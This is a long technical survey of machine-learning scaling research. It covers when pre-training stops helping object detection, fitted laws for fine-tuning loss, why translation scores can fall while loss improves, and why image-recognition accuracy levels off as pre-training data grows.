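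The point at which pre-training stops helping depends on more than the number of fine-tuning images. On PASCAL VOC, another detection benchmark, pre-training still helped with 15,000 images (82.7 with pre-training and 77.6 without, on that benchmark's own metric). He et al. suspect that this is because each VOC image contains about two objects, compared with seven in COCO, and the dataset has 20 categories instead of 80.

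Mikami and colleagues cite these results as agreeing with their law. The gain from pre-training does shrink with more fine-tuning data, as the law predicts, but it shrinks too much. Between 3,500 and 10,000 images, the from-scratch error (100 minus AP) fell from 90.7 to 74.1, while the gain fell from 6.7 points to 0.1. Under the multiplicative law, the gain has to shrink in proportion to the from-scratch error minus the irreducible error. Even if the irreducible error were as high as 58.7, the lowest error in the table, the gain at 10,000 images should still have been about 3 points.

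In *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training*, Zoph, Ghiasi and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison with a stronger network and much heavier data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as flips and rescaling). They also tried a better pre-trained network, which had been trained using 300 million extra unlabelled images.

| Share of COCO | From scratch | ImageNet pre-training | ImageNet plus 300 million images |
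|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30.7 | 33.3 | 35.9 |
| 50% | 39.6 | 38.8 | 39.9 |
| 100% | 44.3 | 43.3 | 43.8 |

ImageNet pre-training raised the score by 2.6 points when fine-tuning used a fifth of the data, but lowered it by 1.0 point when fine-tuning used all of it. The multiplicative law cannot describe this reversal, because a fixed percentage reduction in error never becomes an increase. The effect on the full dataset also depended on augmentation. Pre-training raised the score by 0.3 points with the weakest augmentation and lowered it by 0.7 to 1.0 points with the three stronger kinds. Augmentation may have acted like extra fine-tuning data, since it creates more varied examples from the same dataset.

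Comparing the two pre-trained networks comes closer to measuring the value of more pre-training data. The better network's lead shrank from 2.6 to 1.1 to 0.5 points as the task data grew. The multiplicative law can roughly reproduce this pattern if about 54 points of the error are irreducible. This is weak support for the law because there are only three data points and the two networks also differed in training method.

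ImageNet images were still useful even when pre-training on them did harm. Zoph and colleagues used a detector trained on COCO to label the objects in ImageNet images, then trained on both datasets together. This added 3.4 points over training from scratch on COCO alone when they used a fifth of COCO, and 1.3 points when they used all of it. They suspect the pre-training task caused the harm, because learning to classify whole images discards information about position that a detector needs.

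### Varying both amounts of data

The vision studies mostly compared pre-training with none. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, varied the amounts of both pre-training and fine-tuning data for language models, on two translation tasks and one summarisation task. They fitted

loss = A / (X^α · D_f^β) + E

where X is either the model size or the pre-training data size. When they fine-tuned all the weights, the exponent for pre-training data was 0.21 for English–German translation, 0.17 for English–Chinese and 0.11 for summarisation. Doubling the pre-training data would therefore cut the loss above E by 14%, 11% and 7%, whatever the amount of fine-tuning data. Doubling the model size would cut it by 30%, 21% and 15%.

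Zhang and colleagues chose this product over a sum because it predicted held-out results slightly better on average, but for pre-training data the two were almost tied. Averaged over three fine-tuning methods, the product's prediction error was 0.0068 on English–German and 0.0049 on English–Chinese, compared with 0.0069 and 0.0051 for the sum. On summarisation the sum did better, with an error of 0.005 against 0.007. The experiment had little power to separate the formulas because the pre-training data ranged only from 84 to 283 billion tokens, and the models for the smaller amounts were checkpoints taken mid-run, before the learning-rate schedule had finished.

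Later evidence for multiplying the terms in the scaling law has come mainly from experiments on model size. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* found that a product fitted better than a sum, as did *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026), a study of models that search for relevant documents. Neither result shows how pre-training data and fine-tuning data interact.

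Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, tested that interaction more directly. They trained small language models on D₁ tokens of web text, then on D₂ tokens of code or mathematics. The second stage typically used billions of tokens, far more than ordinary fine-tuning. They compared four formulas for the final loss by leaving out each result in turn and predicting it from the rest. The table gives the errors, in thousandths, for a model with 0.1 billion parameters.

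| Formula | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Product with an interaction term | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Plain product | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Product with a transfer gap (Mikami and colleagues, Barnett) | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Sum | 3.9 | 7.4 |

The best formula was

loss = A · D₁^−α₁ · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ · log D₁) + E

It has five constants, as do the sum and the transfer-gap law, so extra flexibility does not explain its advantage over them. The interaction term, α₃ · log D₁, makes the exponent for second-stage data smaller as first-stage training gets longer, as the falling ratio in the Python experiments suggested.

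Grouping the same term with the first-stage data changes that data's exponent to α₁ − α₃ · log D₂. More second-stage data therefore shrinks even the percentage gain from further pre-training. Once log D₂ exceeds α₁/α₃, the formula predicts that more pre-training raises the final loss.

Liew and Kato looked for this reversal but did not clearly find it. They enlarged a 15-million-parameter model by copying its layers and trained it on up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter, but random variation between runs was too large to reveal any difference. The harm at large D₂ is therefore an extrapolation, unlike the shrinking percentage gain, which has been measured.

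Liew and Kato's experiments also address part of the tuning problem with ossification. The learning rate normally falls at the end of the first stage and rises again at the start of the second, and these changes might themselves disturb the weights. When they started the second stage from a checkpoint saved before the fall, the formula with the interaction still fitted best. Models with longer first stages also had larger gradients in the second, which they take as a sign that the models were harder to train further, though this correlation does not establish the cause.

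Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, got a different result with a different kind of second stage. They trained models on short texts and then on long ones, and measured the loss on words that depend on distant parts of a document. A sum of separate terms for model size, short-text data and long-text data predicted results for larger, held-out models to within 2% on average, and adding interaction terms did not improve the predictions overall. This formula implies that long-text training does not reduce the absolute gain from earlier pre-training. But for each model size, the two data budgets varied only fivefold, and the second was always smaller than the first, so an interaction would be hard to detect. The fitted constant was also negative, which is impossible for a minimum loss, so Qiao and colleagues treat the formula as valid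 only over a limited range.

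## Why can translation scores fall while the loss keeps improving?

Most of the fine-tuning results so far measure loss, which is convenient because it changes smoothly, but someone choosing a translation system wants to know how good its translations are. In *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance in Machine Translation* (ICLR 2025), Isik and colleagues measured both loss and translation scores as pre-training data grew. In most of their experiments the two improved together. But when models pre-trained without French were fine-tuned to translate English into French, their loss kept falling as pre-training data grew, while their translation scores fluctuated and sometimes fell.

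### The experiment

The main model was T5-3B, a transformer with 3 billion parameters. Its encoder reads the source sentence, and its decoder writes the translation. Isik and colleagues pre-trained copies on web text in English, German, French or Romanian, or on a mixture of English and one of the others. A full run covered about 131 billion tokens. The run on Romanian alone stopped at about 67 billion, because going further would have meant repeating text.

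They then fine-tuned checkpoints from these runs on three tasks, with three amounts of translated text for each.

| Task | Smallest set | Middle set | Largest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 6 million tokens | 31 million | 3 billion |
| English to French | 42 million | 210 million | 21 billion |
| English to Romanian | 625,000 | 3 million | 312 million |

The pre-training learning rate fell as the inverse square root of the step number, whatever the planned length of the run. The checkpoints therefore avoid the worst problem of a cosine schedule, which is that the learning rate at each step depends on the planned length.

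### BLEU and COMET

BLEU, the older of the two translation scores in the study, counts how many short word sequences in the model's translation also occur in a human reference translation. A sequence of n words is an n-gram, and the precision p_n is the share of the model's n-grams that match. The score is

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

and researchers usually multiply it by 100. The brevity penalty is 1 unless the translation is shorter than the reference, in which case it lowers the score. Without it, a model could score well by writing only the few words it was sure of.

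Suppose the reference is "She closed the window before she left" and the model writes "She shut the window before she left". Six of the model's seven words match, as do four of its six word pairs, three of its five triples and two of its four four-word sequences, which gives a BLEU score of about 64 out of 100. One good synonym lowers the score by 36 points because no sequence containing it matches the reference. Researchers compute BLEU over a whole test set, which partly evens out these penalties. According to the thesis *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), BLEU is good at identifying poor translations and large improvements, but its scores agree less well with human judgments when translations are already good.

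COMET is a neural network trained to predict human ratings of translations. It compares the model's translation with both the source sentence and the reference, so a translation that uses a synonym can still score well.

### A log law for scores and a power law for loss

For the loss after fine-tuning, Isik and colleagues fitted the familiar power law with a floor:

loss = E + B / D_p^α

For BLEU and COMET they proposed a different formula, which they call a log law:

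score = (log(A · D_p^a))^b

A, a and b are constants fitted separately for each pre-training mixture, task and fine-tuning size. The formula is easiest to understand when b = 1, because it then becomes

score = log A + a · log D_p

If b is 1, every tenfold increase in pre-training data adds the same number of BLEU points. With a = 3 and natural logarithms, it adds about 6.9, so a model with a BLEU of 20 after 10 billion tokens would reach about 27 after 100 billion and 34 after a trillion. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before if b is below 1, and more if b is above 1.

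In all of these cases the predicted score rises without limit, but BLEU cannot exceed 100. The practical ceiling is lower, since two good translators rarely choose the same words. The formula also fails when there is very little pre-training data. For German with the smallest fine-tuning set, the published constants give a score of zero at about 530 million tokens and no real number below that, although a model with no pre-training can still learn to get some words right. The log law can therefore only describe the range in between.

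The two laws also disagree with each other in the long run. As pre-training data grows, the loss settles at E, while the score keeps climbing. An earlier formula avoids this. Gordon, Duh and Kaplan (2021), in *Data and Parameter Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, trained small translation models from scratch on three language pairs and found that

BLEU ≈ C · e^(−k · loss)

If loss follows the power law, this formula gives a score that levels off at C · e^(−kE). Over the range that Isik and colleagues measured, a curve that levels off slowly can look much the same as one that never does. They fitted the log law to the four smallest data sizes, and it predicted scores at the larger sizes well when the pre-training text was a balanced mixture of the two languages. That supports using the log law for modest extrapolation, but it is little evidence of what happens with a hundred times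 more data.

The floor E is also ambiguous. With 210 million tokens of English–French fine-tuning data, the fitted E is about 65% higher after pre-training on English alone than after pre-training on English and French. The task and the fine-tuning set are the same, so the unpredictability of French cannot explain the difference. The difference seems to be the transfer gap described in earlier sections, which the fit includes in E.

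### Where the scores stopped rising

To describe how well a pre-training dataset suits a translation task, Isik and colleagues defined an alignment score:

alignment = P_s · P_t + 0.7 · P_s + 0.8 · P_t

P_s and P_t are the shares of the pre-training text in the source and target languages. For English to French, an equal mix of the two languages scores 0.25 + 0.35 + 0.40 = 1. English alone scores 0.7, French alone scores 0.8, and German or Romanian alone scores 0.

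With the balanced mixtures, BLEU rose steadily with pre-training data on all three tasks. With English alone, it also rose steadily for German and Romanian. But for French, with 42 or 210 million tokens of fine-tuning data, BLEU followed the log law at first and then departed from it, and some later checkpoints scored lower than earlier ones. Pre-training on German alone or Romanian alone gave the same result for French. In all these cases, the loss continued to fall along its power law.

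Falling scores are better evidence of a break than distance from the fitted curve. At 42 million tokens, the early scores after English-only pre-training rose so steeply that the fitted curve nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in data. No translation score could keep up that pace for long, so the scores would eventually end up below the curve anyway. The published prediction errors don't reveal the break either, since they are 0.042 and 0.034 for the two English-only fits where it occurred, and 0.061 and 0.013 for the corresponding balanced fits, where it didn't.

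COMET scores also fluctuated and sometimes fell, so BLEU's penalty for synonyms is not the cause. One unlucky training run is an unlikely explanation, because the break in the English-only curve appeared again in a smaller model with 770 million parameters. Gordon and colleagues found that the relation between loss and BLEU becomes noisy below a BLEU of about 15, but the English-only curve for 210 million tokens lies somewhere between 25 and 30.

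### Does poor alignment explain the break?

Isik and colleagues attribute the break to pre-training data that is not aligned closely enough with the task. Their comparison of German and French is a good test of this explanation.

| Pre-training text | English to German: alignment and BLEU trend | English to French: alignment and BLEU trend |
|---|---|---|
| English and target language, half each | 1.0, rises | 1.0, rises |
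| Target language only | 0.8, rises | 0.8, rises |
| English only | 0.7, rises | 0.7, breaks |
| Romanian only | 0, rises | 0, breaks |
| French only (for German) or German only (for French) | 0, rises | 0, breaks |

The alignment score does not predict the break. BLEU rose for German with a score of 0 and broke for French with a score of 0.7, so no single threshold separates the two outcomes. A French-only threshold between 0.7 and 0.8 would fit the table, but it would only restate the result. The pre-training data lacked the target language in all three cases that broke, but also in three German cases that did not.

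The size of the fine-tuning set doesn't explain the difference either. Isik and colleagues say the break happens when the fine-tuning set is relatively small. That is true within French, where the set of 21 billion tokens showed no break. But the two French sets that did show one are larger than the small and middle German and Romanian sets, which gave steadily rising scores after English-only pre-training.

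Alignment in a broader sense clearly affects translation quality. For both German and French, pre-training on the target language alone worked almost as well as the balanced mixture, while English alone was much worse. With 31 million tokens of German fine-tuning data, the fitted curves end at a BLEU of about 11 for English alone and 20 for the balanced mixture. Isik and colleagues suggest that target-language text helps more because the model has to write in that language. Their alignment score ranks the three options in the right order but doesn't reflect the gaps between them, since target-only text (0.8) scores closer to English-only text (0.7) than to the mixture (1.0).

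*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports a controlled experiment that supports the importance of the target language. It varied the share of Japanese in pre-training from 0% to 10%, kept the total number of tokens fixed, and tested whether adding translated sentence pairs during pre-training improved the model after fine-tuning. The pairs helped most when there was little or no Japanese, and the gain levelled off at about 5%. This shows that a mismatch can hurt performance at a given data size, but not that it makes further pre-training harmful.

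### What the lower scores consist of

Isik and colleagues found that the brevity penalty in BLEU was 1 in every experiment, so the falls came from the score's other part, n-gram precision. This rules out overly short translations as the cause. Faults that would lower precision include wrong words, unnatural word order, repetition and answers in the wrong language.

Answers in the wrong language caused part of a large drop in translation scores in another experiment. *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared models pre-trained with and without documents that contain two languages. Removing those documents cut average BLEU over six translation directions from 22.3 to 9.8. Putting back only the documents with parallel translations, which made up 10–17% of the bilingual material, raised it to 20.2. Without the bilingual documents,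 only about 44% of English-to-German outputs were in German, compared with 87% with them. Quality also fell among the outputs that were in German, from 25.1 to 18.5.

Fine-tuning on millions of tokens of French translations should teach a model to answer in French, which makes this a weaker explanation for the results of Isik and colleagues. Counting how many outputs are in each language would settle the question. Another possible explanation is that the English pre-training data contained different amounts of German and French. The alignment score treats an English collection as having neither, but web text labelled as English contains some translations and foreign sentences, and even a little parallel text can have a large effect. If the amounts differed, the two tasks were not equally mismatched with the pre-training data. Nobody has tested whether this accounts for the contrast between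 German and French.

### How the loss can fall at the same time

Loss and BLEU measure different behaviour. To compute the loss, researchers feed the model the correct translation up to each word and record the probability it gives to the correct next word. For BLEU, the model writes the whole sentence itself, so an early mistake can lead to later ones.

The loss on a single word can improve without the model choosing a better word. In this invented example, a model predicts two words at each of two checkpoints, each time writing the word to which it assigns the highest probability.

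| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct first word | 0.50, chosen | 0.40, loses to a rival at 0.45 |
| Probability of the correct second word | 0.01, not chosen | 0.10, not chosen |
| Average loss | 2.65 | 1.61 |
| Correct words written | 1 | 0 |

The loss falls because the second word has become ten times as probable, though still not probable enough for the model to write it. The translation score can fall at the same time because a small change in the probabilities at the first word has turned a correct choice into a wrong one. More pre-training on English or German could plausibly lead a model to give rare French words more probability where they are correct, without improving its choices. Isik and colleagues did not examine the probabilities of individual words, so the example shows only that their result is possible without measurement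 error.

Translation scores can fall while loss improves even without mismatched pre-training. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues (2021) trained models of different sizes directly on 2.2 billion pairs of English and German sentences, with no separate pre-training stage. Larger models had lower loss whichever language the test text was first written in. Their BLEU was also higher on text originally written in the target language, but on text originally written in the source language, where the reference is itself a translation, BLEU fell beyond a certain model size. The gap between large and small models lasted throughout training, so overtraining did not cause it. BLEURT, a score trained on human ratings, showed the same pattern.

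Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that translated text is simpler and less varied than text written naturally, so a moderately large model soon has little left to learn about it. This explains why the loss levels off early on test sets with such text better than it explains why BLEU falls. Beam search, the procedure that picks a sentence from the model's word probabilities, may also contribute, because they used the same setting, tuned for their baseline model, for every model size.

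The original language of the test sentences cannot by itself explain the French break, because models pre-trained on data that included French improved steadily on the same task. It could still make a mismatch more visible on one test set than on another. Splitting the French and German test sets by original language would test this.

### When the fine-tuning set is large

Isik and colleagues also found that pre-training added little or nothing when the fine-tuning set was large enough, which agrees with the object-detection results in the previous section. The next table shows BLEU scores calculated from their published constants for the balanced mixtures after 13 and 131 billion tokens of pre-training. The constants are rounded, so each score could be off by up to three points, but the differences between scores are more reliable.

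| Task | Smallest fine-tuning set | Middle set | Largest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 12 → 19 | 16 → 20 | 31 → 32 |
| English to French | 28 → 35 | 30 → 36 | 40 → 41 |
| English to Romanian | 8 → 17 | 13 → 21 | 24 → 30 |

With billions of tokens of translated text, ten times as much pre-training adds only a point or two to the translation score. With the largest Romanian set, which has 312 million tokens, the fitted curve still rises by about six points. Collecting enough translations to make pre-training unnecessary is therefore an option for German and French, but much less so for languages with few translated texts.

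One detail of the method conflicts with these results. Isik and colleagues state that each fine-tuning run lasted 300 steps, with 128 sequences of 512 tokens per step. That comes to at most 19.7 million tokens, less than half of the smallest French set. The models fine-tuned on sets of 42 million, 210 million and 21 billion French tokens would then all have been trained on the same amount of text, with no repetition, and the size of the set could hardly have affected the results.

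The reported computing time also suggests that 300 is a misprint. Pre-training for a million steps took 15 to 20 hours, with batches twice as large. At that speed, 300 fine-tuning steps would take about ten seconds, but the reported time is 5 to 7 hours. Isik and colleagues say they followed the original T5 study, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which fine-tuned for 262,144 steps of about 65,000 tokens each. If the real figure was 300,000 steps, each run processed up to 19.7 billion tokens, nearly as many as the largest French set contains. A run on the smallest Romanian set would have repeated the data some 30,000 times, so the results for small sets would depend heavily on when the researchers stopped training or which checkpoint they scored.

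### Other language tasks and a stopping rule

The log law also described some results outside translation. Isik and colleagues fine-tuned the English-only model on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. They report that the law captures the trend in five of the seven tests they plotted, covering question answering, cause and effect, reading comprehension and whether one sentence follows from another. They make no such claim for the other two, CommitmentBank and Word-in-Context. Many of these tests have only two possible answers, so guessing scores about 50% and leaves a narrow range for improvement. Several kinds of curve would probably fit such scores. A later section considers accuracy as a function of loss.

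From their results, they derived a procedure for deciding whether to continue pre-training on a given dataset:

1. Pre-train for as long as the budget allows, fine-tuning a checkpoint from time to time and recording its BLEU score.
2. After three scores, try to fit the log law. If the scores do not rise steadily, compare the best one with a model trained on the task alone.
3. If the law fits, use it to predict the score at larger data sizes. Stop if the prediction is too low to be useful, and otherwise continue to the target score.
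4. If the law breaks at any point, conclude that the dataset is not sufficiently aligned with the task and that more of it may not help.

The advice to track the translation score is sound. For English to French, someone who looked only at the loss would have kept adding German or Romanian text. The fourth step is less well supported, because it treats a break as a sign of poor alignment, but French-only pre-training gave no break on the German task. If "not sufficiently aligned" is defined by the break, alignment cannot explain the break. The prediction in the third step is a better guide, because it can be used to reject a dataset whose scores improve steadily but too slowly.

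The procedure is also sensitive to noise. Fitting three constants to three scores leaves no data to check the fit, and one unlucky fine-tuning run can look like a break. Repeating each run would help, but a run takes 5 to 7 hours, and fine-tuning four checkpoints once already takes longer than all of pre-training.

### How often loss and translation quality disagree

In other studies, translation scores mostly agree with the loss when the training data covers both languages. Zhang and colleagues pre-trained models on both languages of each pair and compared BLEURT with perplexity, which rises and falls with the loss. In their experiments on pre-training data size, when they fine-tuned all the weights, the correlation was −0.99 for English to Chinese and −0.79 for English to German. A correlation of −1 would mean perfect agreement, since lower perplexity and higher BLEURT are both better.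 These experiments also varied the fine-tuning data, so the correlations may mostly reflect its effect. In the matching experiments on model size, the correlation for English to German was only −0.18.

*Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2023) found an almost linear relation between loss and BLEURT for English to German in models trained on two translation tasks at once. Isik and colleagues also saw loss and BLEU move together on their German task for every pre-training dataset, but the relation was sometimes arbitrary on their French task. A relation that holds for one language pair may therefore fail for another, even with the same model and kind of pre-training text.

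The choice of metric can also make translation scores disagree with the loss. In *Scaling Laws of Decoder-Only Models on the Multilingual Machine Translation Task*, Caillaut, Qader and colleagues (2024) trained six models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters on translated sentences in eight European languages. Lower loss generally went with higher BLEU and COMET. On financial documents, BLEU rose from 44.6 for the smallest model to 58.3 for the largest. CometKiwi, a relative of COMET that scores translations without a reference, peaked at 81.8 for the second-smallest model and fell to 81.4 for the largest. Caillaut and colleagues suspect that CometKiwi, trained mainly on general text, cannot score specialised translations properly. If so, the metric caused the fall, whereas the French scores of Isik and colleagues fell on two metrics that both use a reference.

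## Why does image-recognition accuracy level off?

Image classification avoids some of the scoring problems of translation because the model's answer either matches the picture's label or doesn't. But accuracy on many image tasks still levels off as pre-training grows. *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* (Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) reports this pattern across more than 4,800 networks. On some tasks, accuracy stopped rising while the networks kept getting better at their pre-training task.

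### Logarithmic growth up to 300 million images

A few years earlier, *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) had found little sign of a plateau. The team pre-trained a 101-layer ResNet on JFT-300M, a Google collection of 300 million web images, and on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million. Software had labelled the images with 18,291 categories, and about a fifth of the labels were wrong. The team then fine-tuned the models to detect objects or label pixels. Scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of pre-training images. On COCO, average precision was 31.9 after pre-training on 30 million images and 36.8 after 300 million.

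Larger networks gained more from the extra data. Pre-training on JFT instead of ImageNet added 3 points for a 152-layer network and 1.9 for a 50-layer one. An earlier study had found a plateau at 100 million Flickr photos, and Sun and colleagues suspected that its networks were too small.

The training schedule makes the logarithmic trend hard to interpret. Each network made four passes through its subset, which took about 1.2 million updates for 10 million images and 36 million for 300 million. The learning rate first fell after 3 million updates, so the smallest run ended before any reduction. That probably made the small subsets look worse than they were; 150 passes through the 1.2 million ImageNet images gave a score of 34.5, well above the 31.9 from 30 million JFT images. The score for the full dataset was probably too low as well, since it was still rising on the fourth pass. Sun and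 colleagues acknowledge that they based their settings on experience with about a million images.

### From upstream accuracy to downstream accuracy

Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested 16 network architectures pre-trained on ImageNet on 12 smaller classification datasets. They converted each accuracy p to log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), so that a rise from 98% to 99% counts for more than one from 50% to 51%. On that scale, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the other datasets was 0.99 for linear probes and 0.96 after fine-tuning.

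This suggested that progress on one large benchmark would carry over to other tasks. But the networks' ImageNet accuracy ranged only from 71.6% to 80.8%, and the experiment did not test the effect of pre-training data size because all the networks had trained on the same images.

The correlation also depended on the training settings. For linear probes on publicly available networks, it was weak and not statistically significant. Kornblith and colleagues traced this to four settings, including label smoothing, which trains a network to assign the right label a probability below 100%. These settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a point, but they lowered linear-probe accuracy on the other tasks by about as much as the gap between the best and worst architectures.

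Abnar and colleagues examined a much wider range of networks: 2,974 Vision Transformers, 1,593 MLP-Mixers and 249 ResNets, with 10 million to 10 billion parameters. Other researchers had trained these networks for various purposes on either JFT (303 million images in this version) or ImageNet-21k (14 million images in about 21,000 classes). The team tested them on about 25 downstream tasks, mostly using linear probes with 1 to 25 labelled images per class. They used few labels because pre-training matters less when labels are plentiful, as the object-detection experiments showed.

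For each task they fitted

e_DS = k · (e_US)^a + e_IR

Here e_US is the upstream error and e_DS is the downstream error, both measured as the share of images classified wrongly. The constant e_IR is the downstream error the formula predicts for a network with no upstream error.

Researchers tend to tune their largest models most carefully, which distorts plots of performance against scale. Using upstream error instead of data size helps avoid this distortion, because upstream error already reflects how well each model was tuned. Abnar and colleagues also argue that data, model size and training time affect downstream accuracy mainly by changing upstream accuracy.

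They fitted the law to the highest downstream accuracy achievable at each level of upstream accuracy, allowing for a random choice between two networks for each picture. If one network has 40% upstream and 80% downstream accuracy, and another has 50% and 84%, choosing by coin toss gives 45% and 82% on average. Changing the odds gives any other point on the line between them. The upper edge of all such lines, called the convex hull, marks the highest downstream accuracy available at each upstream accuracy, and networks below it don't affect it. Fits to the hull predicted held-out results with about a tenth of the error of fits to all the networks.

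However, this method itself produces some of the levelling off, because the upper edge of a convex hull can be straight or bend towards the horizontal but can never bend upwards. A plateau in the hull is therefore more convincing if it also appears in networks trained under controlled conditions.

### What the formula implies for data size

Suppose upstream error follows a power law with its own floor, E:

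e_US = E + B · D_p^−β

Substituting this into the formula gives

e_DS = k · (E + B · D_p^−β)^a + e_IR

If E is zero, the result is a power law with exponent aβ and floor e_IR, the same form that Mikami and colleagues fitted to rendered pictures. If E is above zero, the downstream floor rises to k · E^a + e_IR.

In a hypothetical example, k is 0.8, a is 2 and e_IR is 10%. Each tenfold increase in data halves the gap between upstream error and E.

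| Pre-training data | Upstream error, E = 0 | Downstream error, E = 0 | Upstream error, E = 25% | Downstream error, E = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 50% | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| 10 times | 25% | 15% | 37.5% | 21.3% |
| 100 times | 12.5% | 11.3% | 31.3% | 17.8% |
| Limit | 0% | 10% | 25% | 15% |

With E at zero, downstream error is almost at its floor after two tenfold increases, although upstream error can still fall by 12.5 points. This happens because a is above 1, so the removable downstream error shrinks faster than the upstream error. The columns with E at 25% are probably more realistic for JFT, because even an ideal network's predictions would not match many of the dataset's wrong labels.

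With positive constants, the formula cannot describe downstream accuracy that falls as data grows, unless upstream accuracy falls too. But Abnar and colleagues found many pairs of networks in which the one with better upstream accuracy did worse downstream. The fitted curve leaves these out because it follows only the best networks.

### Controlled runs on 2% to 100% of JFT

To test whether scale affects downstream accuracy through upstream accuracy, the team trained its own Vision Transformers. They varied the share of JFT from 2% to 100% (about 6 million to 303 million images), the model size from 9 million to 324 million parameters, and the number of passes through the data from 7 to 21. Changing any one of these moved the networks along the same curve on a plot of downstream against upstream accuracy, and model size moved them furthest. Once the upstream accuracy was known, the amount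 of pre-training data added little information about downstream accuracy.

The shape of the curve depended on the task. Accuracy soon stopped improving on microscope pictures of colorectal tissue and aerial photographs of land use. On car models and Caltech-101, a collection of everyday objects, the gains shrank gradually. On ImageNet, the controlled runs formed nearly a straight line. The convex hull therefore doesn't fully explain the early plateaus, which also appeared when the team fine-tuned all the weights on 19 tasks.

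As in a single-pass run, more images also meant more updates, so these runs do not separate the two effects. The formula also fit some tasks better than others. On most tasks, its error was 5–26% of the error from always guessing the task's average accuracy, but this rose to 40–45% for eye disease, lymph-node tumours and a driving dataset. The team calculated these errors on the same networks it had used to fit the formula.

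### Is the floor just label noise?

Abnar and colleagues found that the fitted floor, e_IR, for the same downstream task changed with the pre-training dataset and with the number of labelled examples per class. Neither of these alters the noise in the test labels, so ambiguous pictures and wrong labels do not explain all of e_IR.

This is a good argument against label noise as the only cause, though noise could still account for part of every floor. For a given task, noise can account for no more than the lowest true floor across all settings. Because e_IR depends on the number of labelled examples, it also resembles the transfer gap, which shrinks as fine-tuning data grows.

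The individual floors are less reliable than the general pattern. In most of the 16 combinations of task and pre-training dataset with reported correlations, the floor tended to fall as examples were added. For pet breeds after ImageNet-21k pre-training, it rose (correlation 0.94). Extra labelled examples should not raise the lowest achievable error, so this result probably comes from an unstable fit.

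### Useful features in lower layers

A network processes a picture in successive layers. The lower layers tend to capture simple features that many tasks share, and the upper ones capture finer distinctions. A linear probe normally uses the last layer before the output. Abnar and colleagues also trained probes on earlier layers and compared the probes' accuracy.

For ImageNet, which resembles the pre-training task, later layers gave better results. For colorectal tissue and land use, lower layers did at least as well as the last one, and on colorectal tissue the fifth or sixth layer did better. When the team overlaid the curve of accuracy by layer on the curve of accuracy by upstream performance, the two had almost the same shape. They conclude that accuracy on a task levels off early when the pre-trained network lacks the fine-grained features the task needs.

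Alternatively, the network may learn useful features for these tasks but discard them before the last layer. Using an earlier layer could then raise the plateau without more pre-training data. Comparing layers in networks trained on different amounts of data would test this by showing whether accuracy from the best layer keeps rising after accuracy from the last layer has stopped.

### Worse upstream accuracy, better transfer

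The final layer of a pre-trained network, called the head, turns the network's features into scores for the pre-training categories. A linear probe discards this layer. Abnar and colleagues varied only the head's weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. As they increased the penalty, accuracy on the pre-training task rose and then fell. Accuracy on several downstream tasks peaked at a higher penalty, so increasing it further improved those tasks while reducing accuracy on the pre-training task.

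The proposed explanation is that penalizing the head's weights moves information into the layers below, which are kept for the downstream task when the head is discarded. As the penalty increased, the weights in the upper layers below the head grew, and the last of those layers separated the pre-training categories more clearly. Lowering the head's learning rate had a similar effect. The benefit was largest with one labelled example per class. The best penalty differed between tasks, so no single network was best for all of them.

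Like the label smoothing that Kornblith and colleagues studied, this change in training affects upstream and downstream accuracy differently. The single curve in the controlled runs therefore applies only when scale alone changes.

### Extrapolating to perfect upstream accuracy

Abnar and colleagues define a task's saturation value as its accuracy when upstream accuracy reaches 100%. For many tasks, the fitted value was well below 100%. To test the formula, they fitted it to networks with upstream accuracy below 45% and predicted the results of those between 45% and 50%. The predictions were close, which supports extrapolating by 5 percentage points, but going from 50% to 100% is ten times as far.

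No network is likely to reach 100% accuracy on JFT because its labels are noisy. The team notes that a more exact formula would subtract this unavoidable upstream error from e_US, but they leave it out for simplicity. In the invented example, ignoring it would put the downstream error floor at 10% when the lowest achievable error is 15%. A published saturation value could therefore be too optimistic even if the fitted curve is right.

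A predicted plateau could be too low, because a different training method or pre-training dataset can produce a different curve. The plateaus measured on colorectal tissue and land use images are much stronger evidence that accuracy levels off than the plateaus predicted for tasks that were still improving.

### Up to 100 billion image-text pairs

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) later tested data size directly, at a much larger scale, in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. They collected 100 billion pairs of web images and text, and drew random subsets of 1 billion and 10 billion. They trained networks to match images with text, showing each network 100 billion pairs in total, which took 100 passes through the smallest set, 10 through the middle one and one through the largest. The comparison therefore measures the effect of having more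 distinct pairs, with computation held equal. The table gives error rates for their largest network. The ImageNet test was zero-shot, and the others used ten labelled examples per class.

| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| Bird species | 41.6% | 39.1% | 36.3% |
| Colorectal tissue | 25.2% | 26.2% | 25.9% |
| Caltech-101 | 5.7% | 6.0% | 8.9% |
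| Where a household photo was taken | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |

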